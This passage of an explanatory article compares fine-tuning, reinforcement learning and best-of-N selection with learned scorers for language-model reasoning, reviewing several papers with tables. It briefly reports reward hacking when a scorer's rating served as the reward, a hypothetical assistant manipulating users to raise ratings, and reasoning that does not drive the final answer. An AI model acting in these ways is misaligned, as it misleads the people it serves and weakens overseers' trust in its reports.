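P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

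where k of the n tokens are "key" tokens with error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower rate, e_non. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens are key. With a 1% error rate on those and none on the rest, a 1,000-token text is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried the same risk.

If key tokens remain 9% of the text, however, the decay is still exponential, only slower. The paper's stronger conclusion requires k to grow more slowly than n, which the paper hypothesises but does not measure. Its objection also has less force against the version that counts steps, because a reasoning step is roughly the kind of decision the paper calls key.

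If a model gets each step right 95% of the time but repairs four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the 0.99 column of the table applies. Training can teach a model to backtrack and correct itself in this way.

Selection can also happen before a trace is finished. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that occasional checks by a perfect verifier can limit the build-up of errors. In the example with s = 0.95, checking every step with a perfect scorer and resampling the wrong ones would take about 105 attempted steps to produce a sound 100-step trace. Sampling whole traces would take about 16,900 steps (169 traces of 100 steps each). The compounding argument therefore applies mainly to selection among finished traces.

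### How much data each method needs

Better step accuracy is valuable, but a developer needs data to get it. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare how fast SFT and best-of-N improve with more data, in a setting simple enough to prove results.

In this setting, a question is a string of 0s and 1s, and a trace is T further bits. A rule reads the string so far and outputs the next bit, so applying it T times produces a trace. An unknown target rule, f*, defines the correct traces, and the learner chooses a rule from a class F. The grader checks either the last bit alone, like a final-answer check, or the whole trace.

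With SFT, the learner gets n questions with good traces and picks the rule in F that makes the fewest next-bit mistakes on them. With best-of-N, it gets n questions, each with a base-model trace labeled right or wrong, and uses them to pick a scorer. Each rule in F defines one scorer, which approves a trace if the last bit (or the whole trace, depending on the grader) matches what the rule would have written. The proofs assume that the base model has at least a fixed chance α of writing a right trace on each question.

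The task is *realizable* if the learner's class F contains a perfect rule f* and the SFT traces are exactly those that f* would produce.

The table shows how the expected error depends on n and T, ignoring constant factors. Here a = −log(1 − α), and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs to which the rules in F can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. This dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is.

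| Setting | Error with SFT | Error with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable, last bit graded | d · log T / n | d · T · log n / (a · n) |
| Realizable, whole trace graded | d · log T / n | d · log T · log n / (a · n) |
| f* outside F, last bit graded | can stay at 100% | levels off, at a height set by the best available scorer |
| f* in F, noisy SFT traces, last bit graded | can stay at 50% until n reaches about T · log\|F\| / 2 | log\|F\| · log n / (a · n) |

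In the realizable case with only the last bit graded, lengthening traces from 100 to 1,000 bits multiplies the SFT bound by 1.5 and the best-of-N bound by 10. Somerstep and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can't avoid this growth for some classes. If n is below d · T / 2, its error has at least a one-in-sixteen chance of staying above a fixed level, however many candidates it samples.

Training on good traces has the advantage because each trace shows the learner the right next bit at all T positions. A label on the final answer gives the scorer one bit of information about the result of applying the rule T times, and many different rules may fit the labels seen so far. When the grader checks the whole trace, best-of-N loses only a factor of log n / a, and its large disadvantage in T disappears.

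The comparison somewhat favors SFT, because the two methods use different data for the same n. SFT needs n perfect traces, which someone has to write or find, whereas best-of-N uses the base model's own traces with right-or-wrong labels, which a program can often supply.

#### When no available rule is perfect

The proof that SFT can fail completely uses a single question, 01, to which the target adds only zeros. Suppose T is 5 and F contains two rules. The "majority" rule writes whichever bit is more common so far, and 1 in a tie. The "single 1" rule writes 1 if the string contains exactly one 1, and 0 if it contains more.

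| Rule | Next-bit mistakes on the target trace 00000 | Trace it writes by itself | Last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 of 5 | 11111 | wrong |
| Single 1 | 5 of 5 | 10000 | right |

SFT always picks the majority rule, even with more data, because that rule makes fewer mistakes when predicting each bit from the correct earlier bits. When the rule generates a trace by itself, its first mistake creates a majority of ones, and every later bit is wrong. Best-of-N succeeds with the same two rules, because the scorer based on the "single 1" rule accepts exactly the traces that end in 0.

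During training, a model continues correct beginnings, but during generation it continues from its own output. Researchers have long called this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the resulting build-up of errors in text generation. It also found that perplexity, the standard measure of next-token prediction, does not capture this build-up because it reflects only the average error per step.

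The best-of-N guarantee here depends on κ, the error rate of the best available scorer on the base model's traces. By the paper's formula, again ignoring constant factors, κ = 1% gives a final error of about 8% if the base model is right half the time, but 32% if it is right a tenth of the time. When κ and α are both 10%, the scorer is wrong as often as the base model is right, and the formula guarantees nothing.

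#### When the training traces are noisy

Realizability can also fail because the SFT traces vary. In the paper's construction, the last bit of every training trace is correct and all the earlier bits are coin flips. SFT weights every bit equally, so noise in the first T − 1 bits hides the signal in the last one. With fewer than about T · log|F| / 2 examples, where |F| is the number of rules in F, there is at least a one-in-four chance that SFT picks a rule that is right only half the time. The error bound for best-of-N doesn't depend on T here because the result assumes that F is finite. Each rule defines one scorer, so longer traces don't give the learner more scorers to choose from.

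Human solutions to maths problems also differ in wording and method, though they are far from random. Somerstep and colleagues think this variation partly explains why Cobbe and colleagues' best-of-N system overtook SFT on GSM8K as the training set grew. They expect SFT to improve relative to best-of-N as models become more expressive, especially on tasks with long responses.

The theorems don't cover reinforcement learning, which avoids the causes of both failures. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on traces it wrote itself, so the beginnings match those it will see in use. The reward depends on the final answer, so it doesn't penalize harmless variation in the steps.

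### How reinforcement learning improved a small model

To study what reinforcement learning changes, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model had learned beforehand. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 10. They replaced the numbers with scrambled symbols to limit how much the model could rely on arithmetic it had already learned.

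"Evaluation" problems give a starting number and a list of operations, and the task is to find the result. "Inversion" problems give the operations and the result, and the task is to find the starting number. For example, working modulo 11, someone adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and gets 3. Forward reasoning follows the operations in order to get x + 4 = 3, then solves for x = 10. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first: 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. Either method can solve both kinds of problem, but forward reasoning is easier for evaluation and backward reasoning is easier for inversion.

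The researchers first used SFT on problems with two to five operations to make three versions of the model. One learned only forward reasoning, one only backward reasoning, and one a random mixture of the two. All three solved about 80% of new problems of that length. The researchers then applied GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, either on problems of the same length or on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the longer problems.

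| Version and problem type | SFT only | GRPO on 2–5 operations | GRPO on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only, inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Backward only, evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Forward only, inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Forward only, evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Mixed, inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |
| Mixed, evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |

After SFT, the mixed version picked forward or backward reasoning at random, but over about 40 steps of GRPO it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Training on short problems was enough for it to learn this, which explains the jump from 64.3% to 91.5% on evaluation.

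The backward-only version could not choose its method, so its rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion must come from carrying out the same method more accurately. It improved this way only when trained on the longer problems. The mixed version shows both effects on inversion. Training on short problems left it at 32.2%, because it still made too many mistakes when it reasoned backward through a long problem.

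Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the choice of method the main source of improvement, but the table suggests that better execution mattered about as much. If the mixed version had always chosen the better method after SFT, and executed it as well as the single-method versions did, it would have scored about 70% overall. Its actual score rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, so on this rough estimate, choosing the method accounts for 23 points of the gain and better execution for 26.

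Selection at inference time could reproduce the choice of method. The mixed version uses each method about half the time, so eight candidates would include at least one that uses the better method 99.6% of the time, and a good scorer could favour it. But selection can't make the model execute a method more accurately. It can only search for a trace that happens to contain no errors, which is feasible when problems are short. Backward traces on inversion, for example, succeed 38.9% of the time, or about once in 2.6 attempts.

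If errors are independent, the number of samples that search needs grows exponentially with the number of operations. Success rates of 38.9% before GRPO and 96.0% after it, over an average of 7.5 operations, would then correspond to about 88% and 99.5% per operation. On a 30-operation problem, the model would need about 44 samples per success before GRPO, and after it would usually succeed on the first try.

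GRPO produced no new method in this experiment. The forward-only version stayed near 11% on long inversion problems, barely above the 9% expected from random guessing among eleven numbers. Researchers dispute whether larger training runs can add abilities that repeated sampling doesn't reveal. The experiment also used one very small model on an artificial task, although the main results held up in arithmetic modulo 13.

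### The reply from the selection side

Training brings these benefits only with suitable data. In the same experiment, GRPO on short problems made both single-method versions worse at long ones. The backward-only version's overall score fell from 24.5% to 18.4%, and the forward-only version's fell from 57.0% to 48.0%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains of three to five subproblems, where each answer feeds into the next. GRPO helped considerably if the SFT data had included chains of two, but did not help if the data had covered only the separate skills. They note that other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can teach such combinations, so this requirement may not be general.

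More data doesn't help if training is aimed at the wrong target, as the majority rule shows. Because training changes the weights the model uses for every task, improving it in one area can also make it worse in another. In Karan and Du's experiments, training Phi-3.5-mini on mathematics with GRPO cut its accuracy on Python tasks by more than a third.

A scorer used only at inference time is easier to replace than one used in training. If a company changes its coding standards, or finds that its scorer overrates long answers, it can install a new scorer without changing the model. It can also use different scorers for code and mathematics with the same model. A developer who has trained a model against a flawed scorer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, because the flaw has affected its weights.

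A learned scorer also needs data, and in Somerstep and colleagues' setting it can need far more than SFT when traces are long and only the final answer is labeled. Majority voting doesn't need this data, but it works only when different samples make different mistakes. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that gaps in knowledge tend to produce the same mistake in every sample. If a model has never learned a formula, most of its candidates may go wrong at the same step, and a new scorer will have few correct ones to choose from.

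## The case for using the same scorer in both

A developer who has a learned scorer can train the model with it and then use it to rank the trained model's candidates. On this view, the developer has to decide how much effort to put into each. Doing both is worthwhile only if learning a scorer is a good use of data and ranking still improves the answers after training with the same scorer.

### Why learning a scorer first can pay

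*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines whether a scorer is useful in a setting where that looks doubtful. The data are pairs of responses to the same request, each labelled with the one people preferred. A developer can train the model directly on these pairs, usually with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), to raise the probability of each preferred response relative to the other. Or the developer can train a scorer on the pairs, sample new responses from the model, and train the model on the scorer's ratings of them.

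Training a scorer first seems pointless, because the scorer contains no information about people's preferences that wasn't in the pairs, and sampling from the model adds none. The paper proves that training with or without a scorer produces the same model if optimisation is perfect and the scorers can represent exactly the same functions as the models.

Using a scorer to build the training pairs helped in practice. The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise forum posts. The model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a scorer trained on the human labels ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO. The table shows the percentage of times GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

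| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, with a second pass over the data | 52.2 | – |
| SFT, then DPO on scorer-ranked pairs | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs, then on scorer-ranked pairs | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The paper considers six explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts raised the smaller model's score only from 56.1% to 56.6%, which is evidence against the idea that the extra samples help by making optimisation easier. Scorer-ranked pairs still lifted DPO from 56.8% to 65.2% when all the pairs came from a single model, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on scorers making better use of varied data. Scorers did generalise better than models trained on the same pairs, but the reason remains unclear.

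The remaining explanation is that checking can be simpler to learn than generating. In the paper's maze example, a scorer only has to learn that good routes reach the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a model that writes routes has to learn the right direction at every cell. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions. Training against a simple scorer then limits the search to models that are optimal for some simple scorer, while DPO has to search among all models.

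One piece of evidence is that a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer picked among a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries about as well as a scorer of the model's own size. The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should vanish when checking is no simpler than writing, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this in two ways:

- With summaries limited to two words, there is little to plan. Scorer-ranked pairs raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a gain of almost ten points for full-length summaries.
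- With ROUGE-L as the measure, a summary earns credit for sharing words, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A perfect scorer would have to know every reference, and a model that knew them could copy them out. The ROUGE-L score went from 0.354 to 0.352.

The ROUGE-L result is weaker support than it looks, because a scorer without access to the references may have learned little, and a poor scorer would remove the advantage for any task. All of these experiments also used summaries by small models, so they show only that the mechanism is plausible for reasoning traces.

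Somerstep and colleagues' theorems seem to point the other way, because their learned scorer could need far more data than SFT. But in their setting, each scorer corresponds to one rule for writing traces, so checking can't be simpler than writing.

### Training a model whose candidates will be ranked

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of a single trace. If a scorer is going to choose among N candidates, only the chosen trace matters. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, therefore maximise

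average of R(y), with y drawn from BoN(π, r, N),

where BoN(π, r, N) returns the trace that scorer r rates highest among N samples from model π, and R is the true reward for that trace.

If the scorer is perfect and the reward is 1 or 0, this objective is pass@N, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, the chance that a single sample is correct. Suppose a training step could raise p either from 0.5 to 0.6 on an easy question or from 0.01 to 0.05 on a hard one. Improving on the easy question adds more to the single-sample reward, 0.10 against 0.04. With 32 candidates, however, the model already solves the easy question almost every time, while its chance of solving the hard one would rise from 28% to 81%.

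One of the methods learns only from correct traces, and gives each a weight of

N · q^(N−1) · (1 − q) / (1 − q^N),

where q = 1 − p is the chance that a sample fails. With N = 32, the weight is 0.85 at p = 0.01, 0.13 at p = 0.1, and practically zero at p = 0.5. Training effort therefore goes to the questions that 32 samples might still miss.

With an imperfect scorer, the objective also accounts for the scorer's mistakes. When the returned trace earns more than the average reward, the update raises its probability and lowers the probability of traces with higher scores, because those would be returned instead. When the returned trace earns less than average, the update does the reverse.

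Chow and colleagues tested these methods on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. On MATH, training with a learned scorer as the selector raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%. Training with the true reward as the selector raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, another of their methods raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

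The choice of selector determined whether coverage or conversion improved. Before training, conversion on MATH was 26.8/60.0, or about 45%. Training with the learned scorer barely changed coverage, so conversion must have risen to about 51%. Training with the true reward improved coverage, but best-of-32 accuracy was substantially lower than after training with the learned scorer. This supports using the same scorer in training and at inference time.

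The best result from a shared scorer still depended on a reliable check during training. The scorer only picked the trace, and the true reward graded it. This result therefore doesn't support using the scorer's rating as the reward. When the researchers tried that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did poorly, probably because of reward hacking.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, apply the same idea to responses that have no single right answer. Their objective is

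W_BoN(π, π_base) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where W_BoN is the chance that the best of N responses from the new model beats the best of N from the base model. The usual win rate compares one response from each. They prove that standard reinforcement learning can solve the new problem if the developer transforms the reward first.

Their practical version replaces a response's raw score with u, the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. They estimate u from 100 samples per prompt, then use e^(tu) as the reward, with t = 10 for best-of-4. Moving a response from the 90th percentile to the top then increases the reward about 55 times as much as moving one from the 50th to the 60th. Using u as the reward would make the two increases equal, even though a response at the 60th percentile is rarely the best of four.

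In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models, this raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness in dialogue and up to 8% on summaries, compared with the best earlier method. A negative t concentrates training on the worst responses instead, which helps against an attacker who keeps asking until the model misbehaves. This improved the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses and agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so gains of a few per cent should be treated with some caution.

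### One learned scorer in both roles

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) reports how much ranking adds after the same scorer has supplied the training reward, which neither of the previous experiments shows. The scorer learns from expert traces alone to separate good traces from bad ones.

The good examples are the expert traces and any model traces that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are traces that reach a different answer and expert traces with inserted errors. Without the model's own traces among the good examples, the scorer could learn to recognise the expert's style instead of sound reasoning. The scorer estimates the probability D that a token belongs to a good trace, and the reward is the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D). GRPO trains the model on this reward, and training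 alternates between the scorer and the model.

The scorer learns partly from outcome labels, because the expert's final answer works much like an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier.

The experiments compared three versions of the scorer, which rate only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The last-token version gave the best training results in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows its accuracy in per cent. MedReason is a set of clinical questions, and "ranked" means that the scorer chose the best of 16 traces.

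| Benchmark and model | SFT on expert traces | Trained with scorer, one trace | Trained with scorer, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 93.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
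| MedReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 79.9 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.9 |

Training with the scorer beat SFT in seven of the nine rows, but only the three GSM8K gains are clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. On average, training added 4.8 points over SFT and ranking added another 2.4.

Across the three versions of the scorer, ranking beat a random choice from the same candidates in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with the every-token scorer. That gain is less impressive than it sounds because training had cut accuracy to 38.4%, far below the 70.1% from SFT, and ranking brought accuracy back only to 55.7%. The every-token scorer was the most erratic reward because its mistakes on individual tokens added noise to training.

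The gains from training and ranking overlap. Fanconi and colleagues also used their scorers to rank traces from Qwen2.5-7B after SFT alone. On GSM8K, the largest gain from ranking was 13.0 points, which would raise accuracy from 70.1% to about 83%. Training with a scorer raised accuracy to 85.8% with a single trace. If the two gains were independent, doing both would add nearly 29 points, but it added under 19. The comparison is rough because the scorers came from different models. Still, it suggests that training with a scorer captures much of the gain that the scorer could provide at inference time.

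The best selection method depends on the number of candidates. With few candidates, taking the highest-rated trace worked best. Majority voting improved as the number grew, and score-weighted voting did best overall, especially with more candidates. These comparisons used traces from SFT models trained without the scorer.

### Training on the selected traces

Expert iteration and the method of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues both train the model on selected traces, which puts the benefits of selection into its weights. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also uses the worst of the 25 candidates as an example to avoid.

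*Best-of-N distillation* uses the exact best-of-N distribution as its training target. As shown earlier, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a trace by N·u^(N−1). Balashankar and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with log u as the reward targets the same kind of distribution. Its optimum is proportional to π_base · u^(1/β), which matches best-of-N exactly when β = 1/(N − 1).

If distillation were perfect, one trace from the distilled model would be as good as the best of N from the original model. Ranking N traces from the distilled model would then be as good as ranking N² from the original. Suppose the original model produces a correct trace with probability 0.01, N is 16 and the scorer is perfect. Best-of-16 with the original model succeeds 15% of the time, and so would a single trace from the distilled model. Ranking 16 traces from the distilled model would succeed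 92% of the time, and the original model would need 256 traces per question to match that.

In practice, the gains from this second round are much smaller. The sampler in Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' experiment added only 1.6 points after training, close to the average of 2.4 in Fanconi and colleagues' results. Distillation has to carry over to questions outside the training set, and an imperfect scorer repeats many of its mistakes the second time.

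Distillation isn't always the best way to train for single responses either. On dialogue, Balashankar and colleagues got higher win rates by using u itself as the reward than by using two best-of-N distillation methods, at the same distance from the base model. On summaries, the methods performed about equally.

### When training becomes cheaper than ranking

If a training run costs F and each sample costs c, ranking N candidates costs Nc per question and a single trace from the trained model costs c. Training becomes cheaper after

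F / (c · (N − 1))

questions, assuming equal quality and free scoring.

Take purely illustrative prices of $20,000 for training and $0.01 per sample, with N = 16. Ranking costs $0.16 per question and the trained model costs $0.01, so training saves $0.15 each time and pays for itself after about 133,000 questions. The cost of learning the scorer drops out if both options need one. Other assumptions move the break-even point:

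| Change to the example | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 133,000 |
| Scoring costs $0.002 per candidate | 110,000 |
| The trained model's traces cost twice as much | 143,000 |
| The trained model needs best-of-4 to match the quality | 167,000 |
| Ranking uses 4 candidates instead of 16 | 667,000 |

A company answering 10,000 questions a day would reach the original break-even point in two weeks. A research group with a few thousand questions would never reach it, so ranking traces is the better choice there. The developer also has to repeat the training whenever it replaces the base model. With a new model every six months, training is worthwhile only above about 730 questions a day.

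Using the scorer for both training and selection adds $0.15 per question for the extra candidates to the cost of training. If ranking adds 2.4 points, as it did on average for Fanconi and colleagues' last-token scorer, each additional right answer costs about $6. That may be cheap for a clinical question but expensive for homework help. A developer can lower the cost by ranking candidates only for hard questions, since Chow and colleagues found that easy problems need few samples.

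## Whether each yields sound steps as well as right answers

Most of the results so far count only right answers, so a trace that misreads Henry's trip but still ends at 25 miles counts as a success. That is fine for someone who only needs the number, but a student learning the method needs the steps to be right too. The most direct evidence on how selection and training affect the steps is still the experiment that Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published in November 2022.

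### The DeepMind comparison

The researchers built every version of their system from one 70-billion-parameter model and tested each version on GSM8K. Some versions began with SFT on the human-written solutions. Others began "few-shot", meaning the base model saw five worked examples in its prompt and had no SFT on written-out solutions. Most versions then went through reinforcement learning by expert iteration, using final answers, an ORM or a PRM as the filter.

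The model generated 96 traces for each test question. Versions with a scorer used score-weighted voting. The others used majority voting and returned a random trace with the winning answer. Two human markers then checked the steps behind 200 right answers from each version.

One trace from a few-shot version trained on final answers shows the kind of error the markers were looking for. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the model has to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly works out that he uses six masks a day. It then writes, nonsensically, that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12. The researchers picked this example because it was so bad.

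The table gives the results in per cent. The last column is the share of answers that are right multiplied by the share of right answers with sound steps. The brackets after each trace error give the share of traces that both markers rejected and the share that at least one rejected.

| Training | Selection | Trace error | Final-answer error | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 | 69 |
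| SFT | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 | 81 |
| SFT | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 | 83 |
| SFT, then RL on final answers | Vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 | 70 |
| SFT, then RL on final answers | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 | 83 |
| SFT, then RL against the ORM | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 | 84 |
| SFT, then RL against the PRM | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 | 84 |
| Few-shot, then RL on final answers | Vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 | 61 |
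| Few-shot, then RL on final answers | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 | 73 |
| Few-shot, then RL against the ORM | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 | 81 |

When a vote picks the trace, SFT and few-shot RL on final answers get almost the same share of questions wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. The RL version needs far less supervision, one to four label tokens per question instead of the hundreds in a written solution. But its trace error is 19.8%, against 11.4% for SFT, so it gives unsound explanations almost twice as often. Final-answer error alone doesn't show this difference.

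### What selection and training each contributed

For the SFT model, selection accounted for nearly all of the reduction in trace error. Replacing voting with ORM selection cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Reinforcement learning against the same ORM then lowered it to 3.4%, a difference of about two traces in 200. With PRM selection, trace error was 3.5% before reinforcement learning and 3.8% after. Replacing voting with PRM selection also raised the SFT model's share of questions with both a right answer and sound steps by 14 percentage points. The best combination of reinforcement learning and selection raised that share by one more point.

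The choice of training reward mattered much more when RL started from the few-shot model. With ORM selection in both cases, trace error was 12.4% after RL on final answers and 5.5% after RL against the ORM. Selection alone could not make up for the poorer steps produced by the model trained on final answers. The reward probably made so little difference to the other models because SFT had already taught them to write like the human solutions.

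The final-answer filter also kept every trace with a right answer, even nonsensical ones, while the ORM filter kept only the top-rated trace for each question. So the improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% came partly from selection during training.

The markers in the experiment read traces from a model trained against a scorer only if a scorer had also selected those traces. We therefore don't know how sound a single, unselected trace from such a model would be. Someone who wants to train once and avoid sampling 96 candidates would need to know this.

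The single-trace results cover only final answers. With greedy decoding, SFT had a final-answer error of 41.1%, which fell to 31.2% with RL against the ORM and to 35.0% with RL on final answers. Training thus reduced error by about ten points for a system that writes one trace, compared with about two points for a system that also selects with the ORM. The steps may have improved similarly, but no measurement shows it.

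The vote does give a rough idea of how sound the other models' traces are without selection. It ignores the steps, so 11.4% is probably close to the trace error of ordinary SFT traces on questions the model gets right by vote. Trace errors from votes over the models trained against a scorer would have filled much of the gap, but the researchers reported only final-answer errors for those votes.

### How far the markers agreed

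The ranges in the table are wide because the two markers often disagreed. They gave the same verdict on 87% of traces, but most traces were sound, so they would have agreed often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers point out that a trace with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, whereas mistakes in a trace with a right answer can be subtle.

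Some of the marked errors are also debatable. In a random sample of five traces that the markers rejected from a few-shot version trained on final answers, one trace's only fault was a blank line before the answer, and the researchers say they would have accepted it. In another, the marked step correctly calculates 60 × $0.10 = $6, apart from some stray decimals in the calculator's input. A third is plainly wrong. It changes 0.2 litres of water per foot to 0.2 litres per second, finds that a boat took on 1.6 litres, and then gives 16 as the final answer, which happens to be correct.

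The markers' disagreement affects the two main findings differently. For the SFT model, PRM selection cut the share of traces that both markers rejected from 4.8% to 0.5%, or from about ten traces in 200 to one, so that finding is fairly secure. For the few-shot model, the share that both rejected did not fall. It was 2.1% after RL on final answers and 2.6% after RL against the ORM. The whole improvement came from traces that only one marker rejected, which fell from 20.7% to 5.8%. I read this as good evidence that training against the ORM made the steps clearer, but weaker evidence that it removed outright mistakes.

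Marking 200 traces also can't resolve differences of a few tenths of a point, because with a trace error of around 4%, the sampling error alone is about 1.4 points. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the PRM or the ORM selects sounder traces.

### Why a scorer trained on answers checked the steps

The ORM reduced trace error by more than half, even though it was trained only on final answers. Trace error is measured only on questions answered correctly, so a scorer that checked only the answer could not have produced this reduction.

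Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions at each step with two sets of labels. The predictions matched human labels of whether the steps so far were right 85% of the time, but matched labels of whether the trace went on to reach the right answer, the kind the ORM was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Part of this follows from how outcome labels work. Suppose a trace about Henry starts correctly, with "He rode 20 miles to the first stop", and goes wrong two steps later. The outcome label for the first step is "incorrect" because the final answer is wrong. A scorer given only that step can't reliably predict this label, but it can easily classify the step itself as correct.

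However, the pattern also holds at the last step, where the scorer has the whole trace and the two labels differ only if a right answer follows a wrong step. The researchers suspect that the ORM learned to spot bad steps because this is easier than solving the problem internally, which a model has to do to know whether a final answer is right. The PRM started training from the ORM's weights and saw few marked solutions, so the two scorers' similar performance is not very surprising.

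The researchers warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. In a maths problem, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so a scorer that learns to predict right answers also learns to give wrong steps low scores. Where bad steps help produce a good result, the same training would teach the scorer to give them high scores. Their example is an assistant whose users rate their satisfaction. If manipulating people raises the ratings, nothing in outcome-based training would teach the scorer to mark the manipulation down.

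### Declining to answer

A scorer can also reject every candidate. Uesato and colleagues let the system decline a question when the selected trace scored below a threshold. With the SFT model and the PRM, final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when the system declined 30% of questions, and to 1.5% when it declined half.

Out of 100 questions, the system gets about 86 right and 14 wrong if it has to answer them all. If it can decline, it answers 70 and gets about 2 of them wrong. It would have got about 18 of the 30 declined questions right and 12 wrong. Letting the system decline therefore makes sense when a tutor can take over the difficult questions, but not when any answer is better than none.

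Declining worked better for models with sounder steps. Declining 30% of questions cut final-answer error by a factor of five after SFT, but by a factor of three after few-shot RL on final answers. The researchers suggest that sound steps give the scorer a reliable basis for scoring, though they did not test this. They measured only final-answer error, so the trace error on the remaining 70% is unknown.

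### What answer-only rewards do to the steps

RLVR rewards the final answer, much as the few-shot training that left a trace error of 19.8% did. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) studied how RLVR affects the written steps, using two automatic measures instead of human markers.

*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the steps it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k that it gives to the answer it originally reached. With T tokens of reasoning in total,

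CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything, and that probability never changes, CIR is zero and the steps made no difference. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

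*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the steps alone. After the answer is deleted from the reasoning, another model, GPT-4o-mini, follows the steps to a conclusion, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two conclusions agree and 0 otherwise.

Neither measure checks that the steps are right. The lucky Henry trace would probably get a perfect SR score, because anyone who follows it will subtract 35 from 60 and get 25. Low scores are more informative, because a trace with low SR is too vague for anyone to check, and a trace with low CIR gives little evidence of how the model reached its answer.

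Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded tasks. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests the model's answers were largely determined before it wrote any steps.

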